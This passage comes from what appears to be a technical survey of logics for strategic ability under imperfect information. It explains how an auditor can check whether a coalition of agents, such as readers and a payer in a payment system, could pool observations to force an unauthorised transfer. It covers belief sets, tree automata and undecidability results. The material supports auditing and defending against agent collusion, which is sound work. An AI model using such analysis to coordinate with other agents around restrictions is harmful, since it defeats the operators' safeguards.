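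A and B could always win if they told each other everything, but that would break two privacy conditions that Huang and colleagues add. When w shows tails, B must not learn how v landed, and when the coins differ, A must not learn which one shows heads. A and B can always win and meet both conditions if A sends B one message saying whether both coins show heads. If both do, they play b and d, and otherwise a and c.

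In the logic of Huang and colleagues, the model checker looks for suitable messages as well as a strategy. A message may be temporary or repeat in every state until somebody cancels it. Cancelling can be necessary, for example, if the players toss the coins again and the rules change so that A needs to hear about w. The old message from A could then reveal v to B, which the new rules forbid.

The transfer example also needs less communication than the supervisor receives. Reader Y can tell Reader X its bit, and Reader X can tell the Payer whether the two bits differ. The Payer receives a single bit and learns neither x nor y. Huang and colleagues allow relays of this kind. An operator who only kept both secrets from the Payer would therefore not prevent the transfer.

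Messages may also use up resources. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2019), in *Decidable Model Checking with Uniform Strategies*, object that pooled strategies presuppose "free and unbounded communication" before every action. In their models, each action follows a communication step in which an agent sends everything it knows from its own experience to a group of its choice, using one unit of a resource per item. The members of a group exchange information only if they all address exactly that group. In one example, two robots guard a room and take turns watching and recharging. When the robot on watch sees something bad, it tells the other, and they clear the room together, which neither could do alone.

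After a full exchange, every member has the same information as the group. Alechina and colleagues prove that if all members share everything at each communication step, the strategies that depend on the pooled information are exactly those in which each member acts on its own information. They use this to derive an algorithm that always decides whether a formula of their logic is true. The result also applies to ordinary ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall, provided the models include such communication steps. On arbitrary models, the truth of an ATL formula is undecidable when members act on their own observations.

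Agents in this approach can send only everything or nothing, which is a weakness for an audit. The audit might conclude that a group lacks the resources for a plan when sending a single bit, which takes few resources, would have been enough. Alechina and colleagues sketch a version in which agents can leave out what the others can work out for themselves. For instance, two guards who watch the same security monitor do not need to tell each other what is on it. Any strategy that the algorithm for this version finds will work, but if it finds none, a group with a longer memory or a more efficient exchange of messages might still succeed.

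### Larger groups can do at least as much

A coalition that pools its observations never loses the ability to force an outcome when more agents join. To prove this, suppose coalition A can force the bad outcome with strategy σ, and coalition B contains all of A's members. B's joint observations include everything in A's, so B's supervisor can work out what A would have observed. It tells A's members to do what σ prescribes and gives the others any fixed instruction. A therefore follows σ in every run that follows this plan. If B cannot distinguish a run from the actual one, neither can A, so σ already succeeds on every run where B's plan must succeed.

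If a group is dangerous, every larger group that contains it is dangerous too, which shortens an auditor's search. The proof assumes that the supervisor does not change what anyone knows. If the members actually shared their observations, more sharing could make it harder to achieve an outcome such as "the money has gone and the Payer does not know either bit", much as full disclosure broke the privacy conditions in the coin game.

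A coalition that pools its observations can force everything its members can force by acting on their own observations, as long as both kinds of plan have to succeed on the same runs. If the members' individual strategies succeed together, the supervisor can pick out each member's observations from the joint record and instruct that member to do what its strategy prescribes. This produces the same runs, so the pooled plan also succeeds. The converse is false, because Alice and Bob can force an outcome by pooling their observations that they can't force by each acting on their own.

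The condition about the runs rules out objective ability, which requires success only from the actual state. Under objective ability, the Payer could force the transfer alone.

The supervisor must also be able to tell which agent saw what. Alechina and colleagues describe two agents who each do one thing if they know p and another if they do not. A supervisor could not reproduce this plan if the pooled record contained p but not the name of the agent who knew it, so Alechina and colleagues attach a name to every item. The problem does not arise in the arenas of Dima and colleagues, which specify the facts each agent can see.

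### Rules for knowing how

Some logicians treat a group's know-how as a separate concept and look for the rules that govern it. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) begins with an agent at a fork in the road, where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. Like the player in the card game, the agent knows that it has a winning choice but not which one.

The logic has separate operators for knowledge, having a strategy and knowing how. K_C φ means that coalition C has distributed knowledge of φ. S_C φ means that C has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, even if C cannot identify that action. H_C φ means that C knows how to make φ true in the next state, which requires a single joint action that works from every state that C's members together cannot rule out. Strategies last only one step, and agents remember only what the current state records.

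Naumov and Tao give eleven axioms. Four are standard for distributed knowledge: anything a coalition knows is true, it knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows when it does not know something, and adding members never reduces what it knows. The other seven concern ability. In the table, C and D have no members in common, E is their union, ∅ is the empty coalition, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

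| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | S_C(φ → ψ) → (S_D φ → S_E ψ) | If C has a strategy for "if φ, then ψ" and D has one for φ, together they have one for ψ |
| Epistemic cooperation | H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_E ψ) | The same, for knowing how |
| Strategic truth | H_C φ → S_C φ | A coalition that knows how to do something has a strategy for it |
| Strategic negative introspection | ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ | A coalition that does not know how is aware of this |
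| Epistemic determinicity | H_C(φ → ψ) → (K_C S_∅ φ → H_C ψ) | C can rely on anything it knows will happen anyway |
| Empty coalition | K_∅ φ → H_∅ φ | What is true in every state will be true next, whatever anyone does |
| Nontermination | ¬S_C ⊥ | Nobody can bring about a contradiction, and there is always a next state |

These axioms and the usual rules of inference are enough to derive every principle that holds in all the systems Naumov and Tao consider.

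Epistemic cooperation is the most useful axiom here because it describes how separate groups combine. To see why it holds, suppose C and D each carry out their own joint action. They share no members, so nobody has to do two things at once. If the combined group cannot rule out a state, neither C nor D can rule it out, so both actions work from that state. The next state then satisfies both "if φ, then ψ" and φ, and therefore ψ.

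The rule can explain the danger in the one-try account if we change the arena slightly so that the "paid" and "locked" states still record the bits. Suppose the actual state is 10. By submitting 1, the Payer can make sure that *if* x is 1 and y is 0, the money goes out. Reader X knows how to make sure that x is 1 in the next state, since it sees that x is 1 now and the bits never change. Likewise, Reader Y knows how to make sure that y is 0. Applying the rule twice shows that the three of them together know how to get the money out. The rule applies even though the Readers contribute only information.

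The Payer also shows why the groups must not overlap. It knows how to make sure the money goes out if the bits differ, by submitting 1, and if they are equal, by submitting 0. It cannot submit both, so it does not know how to get the money out.

Naumov and Tao also use the rule to prove that a group can ensure at least as much as any smaller group within it. If a group knows how to ensure φ and new members join, the new members know how to ensure "if φ, then φ", because this is always true. By the rule, all of them together then know how to ensure φ. *An Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Perfect Recall and Past* (Guelev, Dima and Enea, 2011) gives axioms for the pooled logic with many steps and perfect recall that are complete for a large part of the language.

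*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends know-how to plans with several steps. In one example, one researcher knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to prove a theorem from it, so together they know how to prove the theorem by proving the lemma first. In another example, a patient has two problems, and two doctors are each sure of a different one. The right treatment for each problem depends on whether the patient has the other, so neither doctor knows how to cure even the problem they are sure of. With their combined knowledge, they know how to cure both.

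Liu and Wang also allow actions that belong to a group as a whole. For example, one person cannot move a heavy couch round a corner and through a narrow doorway. Two people can, but only through a single coordinated action, which the logic does not split into individual actions. Agents outside the group cannot affect the result of such an action, so the logic is less suitable for an audit in which outsiders might interfere.

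The cooperation rule fails in this setting. First, the groups' plans may take different numbers of steps. Suppose one agent can open a vault for a moment on its first step, while another needs two steps to reach the door, and neither can wait. Each can do its own part, but the vault has closed by the time the second agent arrives. Second, the groups' actions may be incompatible, as when one opens a door and the other closes it. Larger groups can still do at least as much as smaller ones, but Liu and Wang can no longer derive this from the cooperation rule, so they make it an axiom. A plan in their logic must end with the group knowing that it has reached its goal, which pooled ability does not require.

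## How the check is computed

To decide whether a coalition has pooled ability, a program has to find one strategy that works on every run the coalition cannot rule out. It cannot try every strategy, because a strategy prescribes an action for each possible sequence of joint observations, and there are infinitely many sequences. Dima and colleagues replace each sequence with a finite summary of what the coalition has learned from it, then search the summaries for a plan that works.

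### Splitting states by belief set

The summary is the coalition's belief set, which contains the states it considers possible given everything it has seen and done. At the start, the belief set consists of all starting states that match the first joint observation. After each step, the algorithm updates it with the rule

S′ = out(S, c, Z)

where S is the old belief set, c is the action the coalition's members have just taken together, and Z is what they observe next. To compute the result, the algorithm first collects every state that can follow some state in S when the coalition does c, whatever the outsiders do. It then discards the states in which the coalition would observe something other than Z.

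For example, in the retry version, the Payer on its own starts with the belief set {00, 01, 10, 11}. It submits 0, which is right in 00 and 11 and wrong in 01 and 10, so the next state is "paid", 01 or 10. If the Payer sees that the money has gone, its new belief set is {paid}. Otherwise, its new belief set is {01, 10}, so it knows that the bits differ, although it has seen neither.

The algorithm then builds a larger arena whose states are pairs (q, S), where q is the actual state and S is the belief set. It uses q to determine which facts are true and what can happen next, and S to determine which situations the coalition's plan has to cover. The same original state can appear in several pairs. For example, state 01 appears with {00, 01, 10, 11} before the first attempt and with {01, 10} after a failed attempt with 0.

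In the retry version, splitting the states automatically adds a record of failed attempts. Nine pairs can occur for the Payer, and they correspond exactly to the nine states a modeller gets by adding that record to the arena by hand.

Computer scientists call this a subset construction. In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007), Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues studied games between an opponent and a player who sees only part of the state. They proved that the player can force the goal in the original game exactly when it can do so in the game built from belief sets, provided it can see whether the goal has been reached. One direction of the proof is easy because a player can always work out its current belief set from its observations and actions, so any plan based on belief sets is also a plan based on observations.

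For the other direction, suppose a plan based on observations always succeeds, but the corresponding plan based on belief sets allows an endless sequence of belief sets in which the goal never comes true. Every state in one of these sets can be reached from some state in the set before it, so runs of every finite length pass through the sequence. Because the arena is finite, an infinite run must also pass through it. This run follows the original plan and misses the goal, which contradicts the assumption that the plan always succeeds.

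### Searching for a strategy with a tree automaton

A coalition's strategy can be drawn as an infinite tree. The top node, or root, represents the present moment and holds the coalition's first action. Each node has one branch for each observation that could come next, leading to a node with the next action. The coalition chooses the action at each node but not which branch is followed, so its strategy has to succeed on every path through the tree.

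In Dima and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob, the couple's belief set starts with three states, one for each way of assigning the tasks. Their later observations distinguish these states, so the tree splits into three branches, and the strategy can divide the errands differently in each.

A tree automaton is a finite-state device that reads such a tree from the root downwards. A table gives the automaton's states for the nodes directly below each node, based on its state at that node and the action written there. The automaton accepts the tree if every infinite path meets a fixed condition. Dima and colleagues require every path to contain a success state at least once.

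Nobody has to supply a tree. The algorithm only has to determine whether the automaton accepts any tree at all, which is known as the emptiness problem. There are infinitely many trees, but the automaton has finitely many states. According to a theorem in Finkbeiner's lecture slides on automata and games, a tree automaton accepts some tree exactly when the first player wins a certain game on a finite graph. The first player's moves correspond to the coalition's actions, and the second player picks the branch. When the coalition only has to reach a success state, a program can solve this game backwards:

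1. Mark every success state.
2. Mark every other state that has an action after which all branches lead to marked states.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new marks.

The coalition can force the goal if the procedure marks the automaton's state at the root. The procedure always stops because there are only finitely many states to mark.

### When the coalition cannot see that it has succeeded

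If the coalition can observe whether the bad outcome has happened, a success state is a belief set in which every state is bad. But harm can also occur without any member observing it. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude such cases and warn that goals the player cannot observe are harder to handle.

Suppose that, in the retry version where nobody can see whether the money has gone, the account also closes one step after a transfer. "Bad" is true in the state "paid" but not in the state "closed". If the Payer submits 0 and then 1, its belief set changes from {00, 01, 10, 11} to {paid, 01, 10}, then to {closed, paid}, and finally to {closed}. None of these sets consists only of bad states, yet the money goes out on every run. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013) describe the same difficulty in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, where an agent may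 only be able to tell afterwards that the goal must have been reached earlier.

The automaton of Dima and colleagues therefore keeps track of a pair of sets, (R1, R2). R2 is the belief set. R1 is the part of it that the system could have reached without the goal ever having been true. After the coalition takes action c and observes Z, the sets become

R2′ = out(R2, c, Z)

R1′ = out(R1, c, Z), without the states where "bad" is true

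A branch succeeds once R1 is empty, because then the goal has come true on every run that fits the observations. In the example with the closing account, this happens after two submissions.

| | R2: states considered possible | R1: goal may still be unmet |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| After submitting 0 | paid, 01, 10 | 01, 10 |
| After submitting 1 | closed, paid | none |

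Sometimes the system can reach the same state both with and without having met the goal. That state stays in R1, since the plan is not finished until every run has reached the goal. Bozianu and colleagues instead track whether the goal has been met by making two copies of every state of the arena, one for runs on which the goal has already been true and one for the rest.

The automaton also has a failure state for goals with a condition attached, such as getting the money out without first setting off an alarm. If a run that has not yet met the goal could lead to an alarm, the automaton enters the failure state and never leaves it. Suppose every wrong submission in the retry version sets off an alarm. The Payer alone can still force the transfer, but it cannot be sure of avoiding the alarm, because whichever submission it makes first is wrong in two of the four starting states. All three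 agents together can force the transfer without setting off an alarm. The plain formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad has no such condition, so the automaton never enters the failure state when checking it.

The same automaton can check whether a coalition can keep the alarm silent forever. The paths then only have to avoid the failure state and no longer need a success state. Dima and colleagues' formal condition for this case mistakenly allows every set of automaton states, including those with the failure state, so the automaton would accept every tree. Their explanation makes the intended condition clear, but a programmer who copied the formula would get "yes" for every coalition.

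### The transfer example by hand

In the original transfer example, all agents can see whether the money has gone, so each submission leads to at most two branches. The table shows R1 before and after each submission. The last column is blank where the branch cannot occur.

| Version and coalition | R1 before | Submission | R1 if the money goes | R1 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, Payer | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0 | empty | 01, 10 |
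| Retry, Payer after a failed 0 | 01, 10 | 1 | empty | |
| One-try, Reader X and Payer, x is 1 | 10, 11 | 0 | empty | locked |
| One-try, Reader X and Payer, x is 1 | 10, 11 | 1 | empty | locked |
| One-try, all three, bits 1 and 0 | 10 | 1 | empty | |

In the retry version, the Payer alone starts with all four states in both R1 and R2. Submitting 0 either transfers the money or leaves R1 = {01, 10}. Submitting 1 then empties R1. Every branch succeeds, so the Payer can force the transfer.

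The backward procedure gives the same result. It first marks the pairs in which R1 is empty. In the first round of additions, it marks {01, 10}, where submitting 1 always works, and {00, 11}, where submitting 0 always works. In the second round, it marks the starting pair, because both branches after a submission of 0 now lead to marked pairs. Since this takes two rounds, the Payer needs at most two submissions.

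In the one-try version, Reader X and the Payer know x but not y. Whichever digit the Payer submits, one of the two branches leaves the state "locked" in R1. The system can never exit that state, so R1 never becomes empty on that branch and the automaton rejects every tree. The same happens if x is 0. When all three agents pool their observations, they start with a single state in R1, and the right submission empties it at once.

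A coalition of the two Readers fails because the Payer is an outsider. Even if the Readers know the state is 10 in the retry version, the rule for updating belief sets must still allow for both submissions, so one branch leads back to 10. On that branch, R1 stays {10} forever.

All these strategies are deterministic, but allowing random choices would not change any of the verdicts. A randomised plan that succeeds on every run would still succeed if the coalition fixed each choice in advance. Random choices can, however, make success overwhelmingly likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose that, after every failed attempt in the retry version, an outsider sets new bits without knowing what the Payer will submit next. The Payer can no longer force the transfer, because every deterministic plan fails against some sequence of bits. But if it chooses each submission by tossing a fair coin, each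 attempt has a one in two chance of success, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game with the same structure and give a separate algorithm for goals that a player can reach with probability 1.

### Getting the strategy out

If the automaton accepts a tree, the tree contains a strategy. The coalition's next action is at the end of the path that matches its observations so far. Dima and colleagues use this to prove that if the search succeeds, the coalition really has the ability. When the search starts in the middle of a run, the strategy they construct first repeats what the coalition has already done, so it meets the requirement that their definition leaves out.

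During the backward procedure, a program can save the action that led it to mark each pair. This produces a finite table, so the program does not have to store an infinite tree. The coalition, or its virtual supervisor, can look up the next action in the table, and the supervisor only has to remember the current pair, not the whole history. For all three agents in the one-try version, the table has four rows, one for each pair of bits, and the action in each row is to submit the XOR of those two bits.

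The strategy shows an auditor how the harm would happen, which a "yes" alone does not. In this table, the Payer's action depends on both bits, so keeping either bit from the group would make the plan impossible. In the retry version, the Payer submits 0 and then 1 without using either bit, so restricting the Readers would not help, but limiting the number of attempts would.

The program returns one strategy, but there may be others. If the operator rejected only a 1 that came right after a failed 0, the Payer could submit 1 first and then 0. The auditor therefore has to add the proposed safeguard to the arena and run the check again.

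When the result is negative, Dima and colleagues' proof also shows how to take any plan the coalition might adopt and find a run on which it fails. The run either reaches the failure state or goes on forever without the goal coming true. For example, if Reader X and the Payer plan to submit 1 whenever x is 1, their plan fails on the run from state 11.

### Formulas inside formulas

Some questions contain one ability inside another. For example, an auditor of the retry version might want to know whether the Payer can reach a position from which its next submission is certain to work. The formula is ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩X bad, where X means "in the next state".

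The algorithm starts with the innermost part of the formula, ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩X bad. It splits the arena into the nine pairs and looks for a single action that leads to "paid" from every state in the belief set. Such an action exists for {01, 10}, {00, 11} and {paid}, but not for {00, 01, 10, 11}. This step doesn't need a tree automaton, because the goal is only one step away. The algorithm then adds a new fact, say "sure", to the pairs where the inner formula is true. The remaining formula, ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F sure, contains only one ability. If the Payer submits 0, either the payment goes through or its belief set becomes {01, 10}. "Sure" is true in both cases, so the whole formula is true from the start.

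State 01 shows why the algorithm has to split the arena first. The inner formula is false in 01 before the first attempt and true in 01 after a failed 0, so no single label is correct for the original state. In an even smaller example from Bozianu and colleagues, whether an agent knows a fact in a certain state depends on whether the number of steps so far is odd or even.

Each pair includes a belief set, so the coalition keeps what it has learned when the algorithm evaluates an inner ability. Under the standard definition with perfect recall, the coalition would lose that knowledge.

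Dima and colleagues repeat this procedure for every part of a formula, from the inside out. The statement "coalition A knows p" is true at (q, S) if p is true in every state in S. No agent can observe the added labels, because they could reveal something about the hidden state. If the next part concerns a different coalition, the algorithm splits the arena again by that coalition's beliefs. Splitting doesn't change any answers, because each run of the old arena corresponds to exactly one run of the new one.

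Repeated splitting can make the arena very large. An arena with 10 states can have up to 5,120 pairs (q, S). For a second coalition, the belief sets would be sets of those pairs, and a set of 5,120 pairs has more than 10¹⁵⁴¹ subsets.

### How many belief sets there can be

An arena with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, and in the worst case any of them could be a belief set. There can be up to 3ⁿ − 1 pairs (R1, R2), since each state may be outside both sets, in R2 only, or in both.

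| States in the arena | Possible belief sets | Possible pairs (R1, R2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 59,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3,486,784,400 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 205,891,132,094,648 |

The program can avoid the larger numbers in the last column by tracking only R1. The other states in R2 belong to runs that have already met the goal, so the plan doesn't have to achieve anything more in those runs, and the states don't affect the verdict.

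Most arenas also have far fewer belief sets than the table allows, because all states in a belief set must look the same to the coalition. If 30 states fall into ten groups of three, and the coalition can tell the groups apart but not the states within them, only 70 belief sets are possible. The retry version has five states and so 31 non-empty sets of states. The Payer can tell "paid" from the rest, which leaves 16, and only four of these can occur. The full coalition always knows the exact state, so it has just five belief sets.

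Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the computation further by using the fact that knowing more never makes a goal harder to reach. A strategy that works from a belief set also works from every subset of it, so their algorithm stores only the largest sets from which the player can succeed. They call this collection an antichain because none of its sets contains another. They developed the method for goals the player can observe, but the same reasoning applies to R1 when the goal is hidden.

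For the starting states of the one-try version, the antichain consists of {00, 11}, where submitting 0 works, and {01, 10}, where submitting 1 works. All three agents together know the exact state, which always lies in one of these sets. Reader X and the Payer together can initially narrow the state only to {00, 01} or {10, 11}, and neither of these fits inside either set in the antichain.

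## Where the question can be decided and where it cannot

Pooling observations makes a group more capable, but it also makes the group's abilities easier to check. A coalition with a single supervisor has only finitely many belief sets, so the search through them always ends with a verdict. If every member instead acts on its own observations and can remember all of them, no algorithm gives the right verdict for every arena.

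Alur and colleagues had announced the undecidability result based on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and others repeated it for years without a published proof. Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Peterson and Reif had discovered the underlying difficulty much earlier, in work on team games that began in 1979. *Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) describes Peterson and Reif's result as surprising because the games have only a limited number of configurations.

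### Two agents who cannot compare notes

Coulombe and Lynch give a simple game of this kind, played on a device that reads bits and has finitely many states. In each round, an opponent who can see the device's state enters two bits. One teammate sees only the first bit and then enters a bit, and the other sees only the second and does the same. The team wins if the device ever reaches one of certain states. No algorithm can decide, for every such device, whether the team can force a win. This question has the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad, and each teammate has private information, like the two Readers. But the Readers get one bit each at the start, while the teammates get a new one every round.

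Dima and Ţiplea's proof shows where the difficulty comes from, using Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct an arena with one outsider and a coalition of agents 1 and 2. The coalition can keep a fact called "ok" true forever if and only if the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. An algorithm that decides individual ability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

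Each run represents one position on the tape, because the arena has finitely many states and cannot store an endless tape. All the runs together represent the whole tape. The positions are the left edge, cell 1, a gap, cell 2, another gap, and so on. The outsider moves along the tape and chooses where to stop. Agent 1 notices only when the outsider reaches a cell, and agent 2 notices only when the outsider reaches a gap. Agent 1 therefore cannot distinguish a cell from the gap on its right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish a cell from the gap or edge on its left.

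Since strategies are uniform, each agent has to do the same thing on any two runs it cannot distinguish. This constraint carries information along the tape. Suppose the head is on cell 1, the machine is in state q, and the cell contains the symbol a. The instruction is to write a′, move right and switch to state q′. The arena reproduces this in two steps.

| Position | Before | After one step | After two steps |
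|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | symbol a, head here in state q | symbol a′ | symbol a′ |
| Gap | nothing | head passing to the right, new state q′ | nothing |
| Cell 2 | symbol b | symbol b | symbol b, head here in state q′ |

In the first step, agent 1 must name the correct instruction on the run for cell 1, because any other action makes "ok" false. It cannot distinguish this run from the run for the gap, so it names the same instruction there, and the gap now records that the head is passing through. In the second step, agent 2 must repeat the instruction on the run for the gap. It therefore also repeats it on the run for cell 2, and the head arrives there. If the head moves left, the agents swap roles.

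The outsider can always go one position further, so the tape never runs out. If the machine halts, there is no correct instruction to name, and "ok" becomes false on one of the runs. If it never halts, each agent can work out what to do by simulating the machine up to the current step. These strategies are not very complicated, and Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability to the way the two agents' limited observations interlock.

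*Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) points out that the question is undecidable even with only three agents and the single formula "agents 1 and 2 can keep p true forever". It becomes decidable when agents are restricted to memoryless strategies, because a finite arena has only finitely many of them.

For the goal F bad, a program can still find a working plan whenever one exists. If a plan succeeds on every run, there is some number k such that it always succeeds within k steps. Otherwise there would be runs of every length that miss the goal, and so an infinite run that misses it, as in the proof for belief sets. There are finitely many plans for k steps, so a program can try all the plans for one step, then two, and so on until it finds one that works. But if no plan works, this program runs forever,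 and no other program can always recognise such cases. An auditor can therefore always confirm that a group is dangerous if it is, but may never be able to confirm that it is harmless. A negative verdict on pooled ability would confirm that the group is harmless, since pooling never makes a group less able.

### Merging the members into one player

If agents 1 and 2 pool their observations in Dima and Ţiplea's arena, they notice every cell and every gap, so they always know which position the run represents and no longer have to act the same way on neighbouring runs. At the start, agent 2 has to take an action on the run for the left edge that would place the head on cell 1 if it were also taken on the run for cell 1. Agent 2 has to take this action on both runs without pooling, but with pooling it can take it at the edge and do nothing on cell 1, so the head never appears. Both agents can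 then stay idle forever while "ok" stays true, so the verdict is always yes, whether or not the machine halts.

The same step works for any coalition, because Dima and colleagues define a single strategy for the whole group. We can therefore replace the members with one player who sees everything any of them sees and chooses all their actions. The outsiders and the environment become its opponent. In the transfer example, the combined player sees x and y and submits a digit. In *Model-checking strategic ability and knowledge of the past of communicating coalitions*, Guelev and Dima (2008) had already used strategies based on distributed knowledge to make an earlier logic decidable.

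A single player can plan from its belief set alone, but a member of a team whose observations differ must also predict what its teammates will do. To predict a teammate's next action, the member has to consider what the teammate may have seen, what the teammate may think the member has seen, and so on. In Dima and Ţiplea's arena, each step of this reasoning leads one position further along the tape, and there is no last position. Merging the coalition into a single player removes the need for its members to predict one another.

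The outsiders don't need this treatment, even if they see different things, because the coalition's plan has to work against every combination of actions the outsiders could take, whatever they know.

### What one query costs

A backward search through the belief sets takes exponential time in the worst case, and Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. If the input lists the arena state by state, deciding whether one player with imperfect information can force the game to reach a goal is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so this one does too in the worst case. With perfect information, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

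*Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) lists the same bound for a wider class of goals and for an opponent who sees everything. A coalition has to plan for this opponent because its strategy must succeed even if the outsiders happen to respond perfectly.

*Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) uses another game about a machine to show that the computation needed can grow exponentially even in arenas with a very simple structure. A player called Constructor has to write out the machine's successive configurations, symbol by symbol. An opponent called Verifier chooses some of the machine's moves. Verifier may also, one time only, memorise a position and the symbols around it, and later check whether the next configuration is correct there. Constructor does not notice when Verifier does this, so it has to get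 every symbol right.

One player can therefore also be made to spell out a computation, but only on a tape of limited length, because the position Verifier memorises has to be part of the arena's state and the arena has finitely many states. In Dima and Ţiplea's arena, the tape can grow without limit because the position depends on how the run began, which the agents remember but which is not part of the current state.

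A coalition that sees nothing after the start is somewhat easier to check because its plan is a fixed list of actions. *Games with a Weak Adversary* (2014) reports that an algorithm can decide this case with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may still take exponential time. Checking can take longer, up to doubly exponential time, if the input is a compact description rather than a list of states, as Reif (1984) showed in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*.

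These bounds apply to a single question of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad. Formulas that nest one ability operator inside another can require far more computation, because the algorithm of Dima and colleagues may have to split the arena again for each new operator, and every split can add another exponential. This growth is *non-elementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. Belardinelli and colleagues describe the problem for communicating coalitions as decidable but non-elementary.

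The arena grows in this way only if the formula switches between coalitions. After the arena has been split for coalition A, all runs that A cannot distinguish have the same belief set, so splitting it for A again adds nothing. The question "can the Payer reach a position from which its next submission is certain to work?" therefore needs only one split, however many times the Payer appears in the formula. The question "can the Readers bring about a situation in which the Payer can force the transfer?" may need two, because it switches from the Readers to the Payer.

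Formulas about knowledge show a similar pattern. The known bounds for k nested knowledge operators were towers of k exponentials until Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, found two exceptions. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system for purely positive formulas, roughly those that describe what agents know and never what they don't know, and exponential time for purely negative ones. In both cases, deeper nesting adds no further exponentials. The result is for a logic that covers knowledge and past time but not abilities, so it does not directly reduce the computation an audit needs.

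### Acting only on common knowledge

A rule that gives all members the same information does not always make the question decidable, even though it might seem to let them be merged into one player. Diaconu and Dima (2012) show this in *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable*, for a logic in which members have perfect recall but may act only on what is common knowledge among them.

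A group might have a reason to act only on common knowledge. Suppose Alice checks Bob's log to make sure he did his part. If his actions depended on something only he saw, she may learn it from the log. If they depended only on common knowledge, she learns nothing new about what he saw. But a group restricted in this way can do much less. The three agents in the one-try account have no common knowledge about the bits, so under this restriction they could not force the transfer.

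To determine what is common knowledge, one must follow chains of histories in which each history looks the same as the next to at least one member. These chains can have any length, so they can again encode a Turing machine's computation. In the proof, some runs represent a configuration of the machine and others represent a step from one configuration to the next. One agent cannot distinguish a configuration from the step that follows it, and the other cannot distinguish that step from the configuration it leads to, so the chain passes through the whole computation.

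Each agent in this arena has only one action, so there are no strategies to search through, but finding out what is common knowledge would still require knowing whether the machine halts. A modeller who wants a decidable check therefore has to specify that the coalition uses *distributed* knowledge, because "the group acts on shared knowledge" could mean either distributed or common knowledge.

### Information arranged in a hierarchy

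Checking pooled ability can overstate the danger from a group whose members cannot communicate, so an auditor may still want to check individual ability. Individual ability can be checked in some kinds of arena, even with perfect recall.

The oldest decidable case is an arena with hierarchical information, where the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Peterson, Reif and Azhar gave algorithms for such games. The better-informed agent knows everything the other has seen, so it can predict what the other will do under their joint plan. If agent 2 in the Turing machine arena could see the cells as well as the gaps, it would no longer confuse any two positions. Agent 1 would still confuse each cell with the gap on its right, but nothing would connect that pair to the next.

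The transfer example has no such order, because each Reader sees a bit that the other does not. If Reader Y could also see x, the order would be Reader Y, Reader X, Payer. In a deployment, each agent would have to see everything that the agents below it see. For example, a drafting agent might see only a customer's request, a reviewer might also see the customer's file, and a manager might see both of these and the payment records. Two specialists who read different confidential files would break the order, even if a manager above them saw everything. For a single query, only the members of the coalition have to be in order, since the outsiders count as part of the opponent.

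Peterson and colleagues found that each additional level of information, meaning a group of players with the same information, adds another exponential to the running time. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001) proves that this increase is unavoidable in the worst case. When the arena is listed state by state, checking a coalition with one level takes exponential time, the same as for a merged coalition. With two levels, it can take doubly exponential time.

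In *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) extend these results from games to the logic ATL*. They show that if an algorithm can solve the games on some class of arenas, then model checking ATL* is decidable on that class, provided that an arena stays in the class when play starts from a later state. The result also covers games whose hierarchy changes during play, as when a manager and a reviewer swap roles halfway through a project, and games whose hierarchy disappears for a while and then returns.

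The logic of Berthon and colleagues evaluates an ability only over the runs that start from one given state. It therefore uses the objective reading, under which the Payer alone can force the transfer in the one-try version. An auditor can correct this by adding a new starting state, from which the environment moves to one of the four combinations of bits. The Payer then needs one plan that works for all four.

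Hierarchical games have recently become useful for checking *hyperproperties*, which are requirements that compare several runs of a system. For example, changing a secret input must never change what the public sees. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) translates such checks into games with hierarchical information, where it is decidable who wins. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) uses the same kind of game and notes that if the players have winning strategies, they have some that need only finite memory. These can be written down in full, although they may be very large.

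The connection also works in the other direction. Uniformity is a hyperproperty, because a uniform strategy must prescribe the same action on any two runs that look the same. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, use this to translate between a strategy logic for agents with imperfect information and one for hyperproperties. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, but the translation could carry decidable cases from one to the other.

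### Actions that everyone can see

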